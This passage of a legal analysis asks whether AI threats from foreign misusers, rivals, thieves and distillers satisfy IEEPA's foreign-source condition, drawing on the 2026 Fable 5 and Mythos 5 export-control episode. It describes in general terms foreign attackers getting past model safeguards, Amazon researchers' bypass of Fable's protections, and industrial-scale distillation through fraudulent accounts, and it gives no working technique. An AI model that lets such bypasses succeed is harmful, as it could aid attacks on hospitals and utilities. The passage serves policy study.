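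Here American money worsens a foreign problem, the reverse of the antibiotic shortage, in which foreign imports worsened a domestic one. China's technological progress took place in China, so the threat would meet the strict reading even if American investors had supplied a large share of the funds. Biden needed the investments only to justify the remedy, since restricting them was a way to "deal with" the threat, and he did not have to show that they were foreign in any sense.

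The separation lets a president who has found a foreign threat restrict lawful decisions that Americans make with their own money, on the ground that those decisions make the threat worse. Biden's order was still limited to transactions that involved Chinese persons or companies working in the listed technologies. It did not cover an investment in an American chip company with no Chinese connection, even if Chinese engineers might one day learn from that company's products.

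### Domestic problems blamed on foreign policy

In February 2025, President Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China over illegal drugs. He blamed the three governments for failing to do enough against traffickers and their suppliers. Part of the harm came directly from abroad, because smugglers brought in drugs or their ingredients, but it also depended on American demand and on dealers inside the country. Because he blamed the governments, Trump could apply the tariffs to ordinary trade with their countries, even though most of the importers who paid them had nothing to do with drugs.

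President Trump went further on April 2, 2025, in *Regulating Imports With a Reciprocal Tariff To Rectify Trade Practices* (White House, 2025), Executive Order 14257. He described the threat as "underlying conditions", including unequal tariffs and other countries' policies that held down wages and consumption, "as indicated by large and persistent annual U.S. goods trade deficits". He located its source in the "domestic economic policies" of major trading partners and in "structural imbalances" in world trade. A country's wage policy or sales tax could therefore be the source of an American emergency even if its government adopted it for purely internal reasons.

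The argument is that foreign governments hold down their people's wages and spending, so those people buy fewer American goods, and that foreign tariffs and other barriers reduce American sales further. The United States then imports more than it exports, its factories close, and it loses the capacity to make military equipment. Trump also linked the loss of factory jobs to lower rates of family formation and to opioid abuse. Each step needs its own evidence, and a weak step would weaken the claim that the final harm began overseas.

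President Trump supplied more evidence in his April 2025 tariff order than any president did in the other orders. He had ordered reviews of trade policy in January and February, and he received the final results the day before he signed. According to the order, the goods deficit reached $1.2 trillion in 2024, more than 40 percent above its level five years earlier. The average American tariff was 3.3 percent, compared with 7.5 percent in China and 17 percent in India. Consumption made up about 68 percent of the American economy but 39 percent of China's. The country had lost around 5 million manufacturing jobs since 1997.

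These figures show that the deficit was large and that foreign policies differed from American ones, but not how much of the deficit those policies caused. Trump asserted that a lack of reciprocity caused it "in substantial part", which echoes the statute, but he didn't estimate the share. He also left out common domestic explanations, such as low American saving and heavy federal borrowing.

Some of his own evidence points to American decisions as causes. He wrote that the United States had spent decades negotiating trade agreements on the mistaken assumption that other countries would follow its example and open their markets. If so, American officials helped create the "structural imbalances" whose source he placed abroad. He also attributed low military stockpiles to the large amount of equipment the United States had supplied to other countries.

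The trade order could still satisfy the broad reading. Bowman argued in 1978 that foreign forces could make a balance-of-payments deficit qualify, and unequal tariffs are a plausible partial cause of a trade deficit, although economists disagree about how much they matter. The strict reading would require proof, which Trump's figures do not provide, that foreign policies created a large part of the problem rather than worsening one that American saving, spending and trade policy had produced.

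Trump had to explain in his report to Congress why he believed the source was foreign, but he did not supply the missing explanation. In *Actions Taken to Deal with the Unusual and Extraordinary Threat* (White House, 2025), he repeated the sentence about trading partners' policies and referred Congress to the order for the rest.

### A president's statement has been enough

Presidents have been able to start these emergencies by stating that the threat is foreign, and in 1994, 2001 and 2019 they did so without using the statute's words. The omission is probably not a legal defect in itself, because section 1701(a) does not require the president to recite the foreign source in his declaration, and he has to explain it only in his report to Congress. But the messages Clinton and Bush sent to Congress also lack the phrase, so readers had to infer the foreign source from the description of foreign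 buyers.

None of the presidents estimated how much of the threat was domestic or explained what made the foreign part "substantial". The trade order has the most evidence and is the only one with figures on the size of the problem, but its foreign source is also the easiest to dispute. Trump may have included the figures because the foreign connection was less obvious, or because his lawyers expected importers to sue.

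Several findings also treat a gap in American regulation as part of a foreign threat. Clinton and Bush objected to "unrestricted access", and Trump objected to "unrestricted acquisition or use" in 2019 and to "minimal restrictions" in 2026. Congress could have closed each gap by statute. The threat still has a foreign source if someone abroad is likely to exploit the gap, just as a burglar is still the source of a burglary when the owner has left the door open. But foreigners could exploit almost any gap in American rules. If that possibility were enough, a president could use IEEPA to write many of the rules that Congress had declined to pass.

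Over three decades, the longest causal chain that a president has used to connect a foreign source to a threat has grown. In 1994 the concern was that a foreign buyer would obtain a sensitive product directly, and in 2015 it was that a foreign hacker would attack an American computer. By 2023 the concern was that American money might speed up research that could later improve a foreign military. In 2025 the chain ran from other countries' wages and taxes to the strength of American industry. The trend is not perfectly steady, since the 2026 grid order relies on a shorter chain than the 2025 trade order. The 2025 reasoning also had some precedent, because Presidents Johnson and Nixon had treated the balance of payments as an emergency under the older law.

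Presidents' explanations of these threats have reached further into domestic matters than their remedies have. These orders restricted exports, imports, foreign equipment, investments in foreign companies, and the property of people involved in foreign attacks. Even the power to have an American utility remove installed equipment covers only equipment that foreigners made or operate. No president used these orders to make an American company stop making or operating its own product on the ground that the product itself was dangerous.

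### What past practice can prove

A government lawyer defending a new finding would cite these orders as precedents. An opponent could object that a president does not gain a power just because nobody stopped him from using it. An order that no court has examined shows that a president and his lawyers thought it lawful, or at least defensible, but it is weaker evidence that they were right.

The people affected may also have had little reason to dispute that the threat had a foreign source. Exporters in 1994 faced the same controls as under the expired statute. A hacker in another country whose account the Treasury froze would gain nothing by arguing that cyberattacks were a domestic problem. Importers did challenge the 2025 tariffs, but the Supreme Court ruled for them on a separate ground.

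The act's history strengthens the objection. Congress wrote the foreign-source condition because presidents had spent decades stretching the earlier law to cover domestic problems. A president who argues that long use has loosened the condition is making the kind of argument Congress meant it to end.

The best reply is that Congress has known about these emergencies and left most of them in place. It has often gone further and directed presidents to use IEEPA to impose sanctions, as Casey and colleagues noted in a 2020 edition of their survey. They also reported that some scholars believe Congress and the courts have let IEEPA become as unchecked as the law it replaced, while others see it as a quick way for presidents to carry out what Congress wants.

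The reply is strongest for export controls. The House committee described that use before the act passed, presidents reported it openly, and Congress let the controls rest on the 2001 emergency for 17 years before it replaced the old statute. When legislators know how a president reads a law and then build on that reading, their conduct is some evidence of what the law means.

Congress's silence on the other orders is harder to interpret. A president can renew an emergency without a vote, while Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to end one over his veto. Members may leave an emergency alone because they approve of it, lack the votes to end it, or have other priorities. Both chambers did vote against some of the tariffs.

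Past presidential practice therefore supports some claims of a foreign source much better than others. A president who wants to stop foreigners from obtaining dangerous American technology can cite decades of export orders that Congress accepted. But if a president argues that a domestic problem has a foreign source because other countries' policies contributed to it, the main precedent under IEEPA is a trade emergency whose tariffs lasted less than a year.

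## Foreign rivals and foreign users as the source of an AI threat

Two arguments could support treating an American AI model as part of a foreign threat. The misuse argument is that the people who would use the model in an attack are abroad. The race argument is that a rival state's progress pushes American labs to take risks they would otherwise avoid. The misuse argument resembles the export-control emergencies of 1994 and 2001, in which presidents worried about what foreigners would do with American technology. The race argument is closer to the 2025 trade emergency, because both attribute harm inside the United States to policies that another country adopted for its own reasons.

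No president appears to have declared an IEEPA emergency over an AI threat from foreign rivals or foreign users. The Commerce Department restricted two American models in June 2026 because of what foreigners might do with them, but it used export-control law.

### Misuse by attackers abroad

The misuse argument depends on a chain of events. An American lab trains a model that can find unknown flaws in software and write programs to exploit them. The lab sells access to the model over the internet. Someone in another country gets an account, perhaps by hiding where he is, and gets past the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests. The model gives him help he could not easily have found elsewhere, and he uses that help to attack an American hospital or power company.

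The lab takes the first two steps in the United States, but the attacker takes the rest abroad. He acts after the lab has made all its decisions, and he is the only person in the chain who wants the harm. He is therefore much like the foreign hacker who rents servers in Virginia, whose attack has a foreign source under both the broad and the strict reading.

A president might not need to declare a new emergency, because President Obama's 2015 finding already covers cyberattacks directed from abroad. But a president worried about foreign terrorists using a model to make a biological weapon would need a new finding. LawAI's legal memorandum *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* suggested that the government could use IEEPA to require American labs to pass safety evaluations before they sell subscriptions abroad. Such a subscription is a contract in which a foreigner has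 an interest, which helps meet the foreign-interest requirement.

The argument is weaker if the attacker could get the same help elsewhere. Some developers, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. On that evidence, a new American model gives foreign hackers an advantage over what open-weight models offer for roughly half a year. After that, the hackers would still be a foreign threat, but restricting the American model would do little to "deal with" it.

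The argument that the threat meets the foreign-source condition is weakest in assuming that the attacker is abroad. A criminal in Ohio can buy the same subscription as a foreign attacker and use the same trick to get past the safeguards.

### What share of misusers must be foreign

The required size of the foreign share depends partly on what a court counts. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a model for cyberattacks. Of these, 850 are in the United States and would cause an average of $20,000 in damage each, or $17 million in total. The other 150 are abroad and would cause an average of $400,000 each, or $60 million in total, because some of them work for foreign governments. The people abroad are 15 percent of the misusers but would cause 78 percent of the damage.

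Damage is a better measure than the number of people, because section 1701(a) concerns a threat. It also fits the words "unusual and extraordinary". If domestic criminals could cause only the kind of losses that police deal with every year, but foreign intelligence services could shut down a power grid, the foreign users would make the threat extraordinary.

If foreigners accounted for a quarter or a third of the expected damage, that would probably be enough on the broad reading. A third might also be enough on the strict reading if the foreigners plan and launch the attacks themselves. If the 150 foreigners in the example were no more dangerous than the Americans, their share would fall to 15 percent, which would be doubtful on the broad reading and probably too little on the strict one.

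A president can avoid most of the work of calculating what share of the misuse is foreign by writing the foreign source into his description of the threat, as Obama did in 2015. An emergency over "foreign misuse of American AI models" includes only foreign misusers by definition. The foreign share would then matter for the remedy. An order that blocked foreign accounts would plainly deal with foreign misuse, but one that also blocked Americans would need further justification, such as evidence that foreigners were hiding behind American accounts. The president would also have to identify a foreign interest in an American customer's subscription.

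Someone defending a lab could rely on the strict reading and object that a model differs from a rented server. The hacker in the server example already knew how to attack a hospital, but a powerful model could supply that skill to people abroad who had been harmless. On this view, the danger begins when an American company releases the model, and the foreign user merely takes advantage of it. The objection has some force if most of the likely attackers are amateurs. It is weaker if they are foreign intelligence services, which had the intention and much of the skill before the model existed.

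### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on June 9, 2026. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong protections against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organizations that used it to defend computer systems. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cited a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and that officials had not objected.

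Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11. Jassy also said he was worried about the cyber abilities of frontier models from all labs, as Fortune (2026) reported.

On June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", according to an Anthropic source quoted by Axios. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprinted this wording from a Bloomberg report. The restriction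 covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, but not permanent residents.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at once, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

#### The legal basis

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identified the two provisions he cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that allows a license requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither provision is part of IEEPA, and neither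 required President Trump to declare an emergency or find that a threat had a foreign source.

Lawyers doubted that the two provisions supported such a broad order. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners from every country. It was also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user never receives the weights. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because members thought existing law did not cover it. He still considered the legal framework plausible on its face.

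IEEPA might have been harder to use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considered whether the government could have relied on the 2019 emergency over foreign technology in American networks, and called that theory "even shakier". President Trump issued the 2019 order to deal with technology entering the country, and IEEPA exempts informational materials, which may include a model's answers. A president could solve the first problem by declaring a new emergency, but could not remove the exemption because Congress wrote it into the act.

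#### The two accounts of the danger

On June 13, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's account. He said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards, and that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. According to Sacks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the government then reluctantly imposed the controls. The same day, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was or how the White House had learned of the access. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised Chinese access in their talks about the bypass,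 and that it already prohibited use of its products from within China.

Anthropic thought the danger was slight. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company described the bypass as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and said this had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who was shown Amazon's report by Anthropic, also thought the government's response was disproportionate.

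Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. The models tested included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If these results are right, a foreign attacker who lost access to Fable could have done the same work with a Chinese model. The tests suggest that this bypass added little to the threat from abroad, but they do not rule out a more serious one, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result.

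#### How the controls ended

The controls lasted 18 days. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and would let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to approved organizations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it said stopped the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models.

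No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the government had exceeded both the export-control statute and IEEPA (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). Legion dropped the case after access returned.

### A rule for foreigners that shut down an American product

A government lawyer might cite the June episode as evidence that a dangerous American model can be a foreign threat, and some facts support that view. Lutnick relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence, and his officials examined the risk of diversion. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, said the decision was based on "the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026).

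Other facts suggest that officials were worried about the product regardless of who used it. They first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model, which would have affected Americans and foreigners equally. The order they then issued left Anthropic free to serve Americans, any of whom could have tried the same bypass. The repair that helped end the dispute changed the safeguards for all users.

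Anthropic closed the models to Americans because the order barred it from serving foreigners and it could not tell which of its customers were foreign. It would have had to do this whatever the reason for the order, so the shutdown does not show where the danger came from. The same order might have a different effect next time. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality.

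Lutnick's June order also restricted people by nationality, while IEEPA's foreign-source condition concerns where a threat originates. A French engineer at Anthropic's office in San Francisco is a foreign person under the export rules, but he is not "outside the United States". A president who imposed the same restrictions under an IEEPA emergency would need to explain how such employees were connected to a threat from abroad. He might answer that a foreign government could recruit them, but he would need evidence.

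The controls also gave the government influence over releases inside the country. On June 26 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Kessler told the House hearing that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the administration's voluntary review process. If a president used IEEPA in the same way, a challenger could argue that the foreign threat was a pretext for licensing domestic products, so the order did more than "deal with" the declared threat.

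### The race with China

The race argument concerns harm that could occur even if no foreigner had access to the American model. In this scenario, China's AI companies make progress with their government's support, and American labs, or the officials who oversee them, conclude that China may pull ahead. A lab then shortens its safety tests or releases a model it does not fully understand, and the model does serious damage in the United States. A president would say that Chinese competition was the source of the damage.

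Evidence on how far China is behind offers a check on the first two links. On Epoch AI's general index of model ability, the best open-weight models have trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3, and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, 177 days behind.

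Those figures may make China look closer than it is. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. Open-weight models are also an imperfect stand-in for Chinese AI, since Chinese companies keep some models closed and some open models are American.

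China is much further behind in making chips. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its Chinese rival Huawei in 2026. The supply of this memory limits how many AI chips a company can make. By 2028, the memory gap should shrink to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte should grow from nearly three times to nine times. Multiplying these figures gives Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's total output of computing power in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028.

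Chinese labs do not depend on Huawei alone, however. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. How fast China can advance in AI therefore depends partly on the chips the US government lets it buy.

On this evidence, China is a close follower that may struggle to take the lead. Its models can still put American labs under commercial pressure. In July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quoted a technology executive who said that cheaper models could do many routine tasks at as little as one-fiftieth of the cost. But a 93-day lead leaves some time for caution. Even if a lab stopped all work during the 30-day government review that President Trump requested in June, it would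 lose about a third of that lead, and a lab can keep training new models while it waits.

The lead might also shrink more slowly than a simple countdown implies. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argued that what matters is how large the gap would be if American labs slowed down. Some of China's ability comes from the United States, partly through smuggled chips and copied model outputs, so Chinese labs would have less to copy if American progress slowed. The paper favored slowing down American companies even without an agreement with China.

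The United States and China may also be pursuing different goals in AI. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers were not trying to achieve artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human abilities. American labs could still cut corners because they believed otherwise. But if they were wrong, they would be doing so more because of an American mistake about China than because of anything China had done.

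### Whether the lab's choice breaks the chain

The race argument is weakest at the lab's decision to take the risk, because China does not order an American lab to skip a safety test, pay it to do so or control what it releases. Suppose a foreign airline cuts its fares, and an American airline responds by saving money on engine maintenance. If one of the American airline's planes crashes as a result, few people would say that the crash had a foreign source, even if the fare cut explains why the airline wanted to save money.

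A threat can be foreign even when it depends on an American's choice. In the 2019 emergency, Americans chose to buy the foreign equipment, but an adversary abroad still had to exploit it. The race argument differs because nobody abroad has to act after the lab makes its choice.

How freely a lab chooses to hurry because of China depends on its alternatives. If taking an extra month to be careful would let China gain a decisive military advantage, the lab could reasonably say it had no real choice. The evidence on models and chips does not currently support such a strong claim. If the government ordered a lab to hurry because of China, the lab would have less freedom, but officials in Washington would still have made the decision.

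American labs also compete with each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete more closely with one another than with any Chinese company, so a lab that paused would probably lose customers first to an American rival. Much of the pressure to release models quickly would remain even if every Chinese lab closed. In the June dispute, Sacks said Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety, which is a commercial motive, and he did not blame China for the company's alleged carelessness.

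Supporters of the race argument can reasonably reply to the point about domestic rivals that Congress could slow all the American labs at once but has no such power over China. Fear of China may be why Congress does not act, in which case the foreign rival keeps the domestic race going. On the broad reading, this could satisfy the foreign-source condition if a president had evidence such as internal documents showing that a lab had dropped a particular test because of a Chinese release. Even on that reading, general statements about competition should not suffice, because they would not show that the foreign contribution was substantial.

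The strict reading is much less favorable to the supporter, who would have to argue that the race itself is the danger and that, as in an arms race, one of its two sides is abroad. But the harmful model, the decision to release it and most of the competitive pressure are in the United States. China's progress makes the risk worse but doesn't create it, so the argument should fail.

A president could try to defend the race argument by declaring China's progress the threat, as President Biden did in his 2023 order on American investment. The source of the threat would then be abroad on either reading. But slowing an American lab would not "deal with" Chinese progress, and would probably help China catch up. If the president instead declared reckless American development the threat, restraining the lab would be a sensible remedy, but he would again have to show that the recklessness came from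 abroad.

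## Theft and copying of American models by foreign actors

Foreign theft fits the foreign-source condition better than foreign competition does, because a thief acts directly against the lab, while a rival only puts pressure on it. If the thief is abroad, or takes orders from someone abroad, a substantial part of the threat's source is outside the United States on both the broad and the strict reading of the condition.

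Model weights are the most valuable thing a thief could take. Stolen trade secrets, such as chip designs or training software, would save a competitor time, but the competitor would still have to build and train something. In distillation, a customer sends a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. This copies some of the first model's abilities without a break-in or access to its weights.

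The best-documented recent cases concern trade secrets and distillation. In neither did anyone obtain the weights of a leading American model.

### The Ding prosecution

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential files to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's custom AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a network card that speeds up communication between them. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* adds that by around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer at a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was setting up his own AI company in China, and he told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

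In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Judge Vince Chhabria found the evidence for this insufficient and acquitted him of those counts on August 20. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reported that the judge saw no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give its officials any secrets. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 he wanted to "make money off the Chinese government".

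Former Google engineer Ding's espionage convictions were overturned, but his theft convictions stand, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. He was sentenced to 11 months and 29 days, Rosen (2026) reported in *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* described him as appealing his conviction.

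The acquittal matters less under IEEPA than it did in the criminal case. Section 1701(a) concerns where a threat comes from and does not require a foreign government to be behind it, so a private company in Shanghai can be a foreign source. But the president must also find that the threat is "unusual and extraordinary", which is harder to justify for an engineer acting for personal profit than for a foreign intelligence service.

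### The distillation disputes

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent the House select committee on China a memo accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. OpenAI said it had detected new methods of evading its defenses, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Google and xAI have made similar accusations against Chinese companies, as Mahmood noted in written testimony for an April hearing of the same committee.

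Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on February 23, 2026, reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly used proxy services, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

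Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, the technical data attached to requests, and in some cases observations by other companies. It said that data from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

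In September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made the accusations official in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' AI development and said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. They thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which does not mean that it directed them.

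Some details in the advisory are puzzling. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. Their list of models that Moonshot used also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to Anthropic's allegations when TechInformed reported them in February. In response to such accusations, China's embassy in Washington said that the country attached great importance to protecting intellectual property and opposed "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies", according to Michigan Public (2026). A Chinese official called the claims groundless and a smear on the country's AI industry, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies 'Exploiting' AI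 Models*.

These are still allegations, unlike Ding's thefts, which prosecutors proved to a jury. The American companies compete with those they accuse, and Anthropic used its findings to argue for export controls. But some evidence comes from the Chinese side. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found Chinese organizations using the output of American models to train their own, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). An unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) also said Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly because American defenses against distillation had improved. Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

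Chinese companies have therefore probably copied American models on a large scale, but it is much less clear how far their progress depends on this copying. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) pointed out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic had measured distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole.

If the allegations are true, the threat's source is foreign on both readings, because companies in China chose the models to copy, designed the questions and trained their own models on the answers. The American servers that produced those answers were tools, like servers that a foreign hacker rents in Virginia.

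A challenger would do better to argue that distillation is not an extraordinary threat. AI labs routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and a customer who breaks a company's terms of service has usually only broken a contract. The government could reply with Anthropic's argument that copied models are unlikely to keep the originals' safeguards, and that foreign militaries and intelligence agencies could then use those models.

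### Sanctions and proposed sanctions

On April 23, 2026, the White House released a memorandum on distillation by Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy. Kratsios wrote that foreign entities based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reported. He promised to share information with American labs and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. The memorandum was a policy statement and imposed no sanctions, according to The Next Web.

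A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to determine which foreign entities had extracted abilities from American models. It would create a public list of those entities and let the president block their property under IEEPA. The bill describes extraction attacks as a threat to American national security and foreign policy. If Congress passed it, that language would help a president defend a finding that the attacks pose such a threat. After the committee vote, the bill still needed the approval of both chambers and the president's signature.

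The Commerce Department could also add the companies to its Entity List, which would require a license to send them American goods and technology. It had not done so over distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

The government has gone further against trade secret theft. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, requires sanctions on foreigners who commit or benefit from significant thefts. When the president sanctions an entity, he must choose at least five measures from a list that includes blocking its property under IEEPA, according to the text on GovInfo.

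On October 19, 2026, the State Department used this law to sanction Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which Ding had founded; MiraclePlus, a Chinese firm that invests in start-ups; and three related entities. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reported that Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The sanctions restrict these entities and Americans who want to finance them, but do not require Google to protect its secrets better.

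### An employee paid from abroad

If a foreign company pays an engineer in California to copy his employer's model weights, a substantial part of the threat's source is foreign under both readings, as it was in the case of the paid saboteur in Texas.

Payment alone is weaker evidence that a foreign employer caused the theft, because the engineer may have taken the files on his own initiative and found the employer afterwards. The order of events can be hard to establish. Ding began uploading files in about May 2022 and was discussing the Chinese job by around June. Because both dates are approximate, the talks may have prompted the theft, or Ding may already have decided on it.

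Foreign governments can also encourage theft without contacting the thief. In its 2025 indictment of Ding, the Justice Department described Chinese talent programs that offered salaries, research funds and laboratory space to people who brought back research from abroad. Such an offer is a stronger influence than a website that praises theft, because it promises a reward. On the broad reading, the offer's influence could be substantial if the employee knew about it and hoped to benefit. The strict reading would require evidence that the employee would probably not have stolen the files without the offer. Ding applied to a program in Shanghai only in late 2023, months after his uploads had ended, so the application is weak evidence of why he started.

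A president could avoid the question of motive by describing the threat as the use of stolen American technology in China. President Clinton similarly described the 1994 export-control threat as foreign access to American goods and technology. The danger from the stolen Google files came largely from what a company in China might build with them. If the president could show that this danger was serious, its source would be foreign on the broad reading and probably on the strict one, even if Ding thought of the theft himself.

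### An American thief and a foreign buyer

An American might steal a model's weights from his employer over a grudge and only later look for a buyer. If a foreign intelligence service buys them, the theft has a domestic source, but the service's plans for the model have a foreign one. The foreign part of the threat is substantial on the broad reading. It should also be substantial on the strict reading if the president declares an emergency over what the buyer will do, but not if he declares one over theft by employees of American labs.

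The strict reading is easier to satisfy if foreign buyers were already advertising for stolen models, because their demand may have helped cause the theft. If the thief sells only to criminals in the United States, the threat has no foreign source on either reading, however dangerous the model is.

On February 24, 2026, the Treasury used IEEPA to sanction Operation Zero, a Russian broker of hacking tools, over the theft and resale of American cyber tools that were trade secrets. Baker McKenzie reported that the Treasury relied on President Obama's 2015 cyber order. A president could cite this case to support sanctions on a foreign buyer of stolen model weights. It is much weaker support for restricting the lab that lost them, because the Treasury's target was the broker.

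### A lab that publishes its weights

If an American company publishes a model's weights, as Amazon did with Ergo, a foreign government can download them. A president could not call this theft and would have to rely on the misuse argument, showing what people abroad were likely to do with the model.

On the broad reading, the result would again depend on the foreign users' share of the expected damage. The strict reading is harder to satisfy for published weights than for a model that customers use over the internet. A lab can't recall downloaded weights the way it can close a subscriber's account, so more of the danger depends on its original decision to publish. The strict reading might still cover foreign intelligence services, but probably not amateurs abroad who became dangerous only because of the release.

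Even a president who met the foreign-source condition would have trouble stopping an American company from publishing its model weights. LawAI explained that export rules generally do not cover software that its owner has made freely available. IEEPA's exemption for informational materials might also protect the weights. Before the release, the American company may be the weights' only owner, so there would be no obvious foreign interest in them.

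### Weak security before a theft

A president might want to act before anyone steals a model, for example when a lab keeps its weights on poorly protected servers and foreign intelligence services want them. IEEPA does not require the harm to have happened already, and presidents have declared emergencies over predicted harms. The August 2026 notice that renewed the emergency over American investment still covers countries that merely "have the ability to exploit" that investment (Federal Register, 2026).

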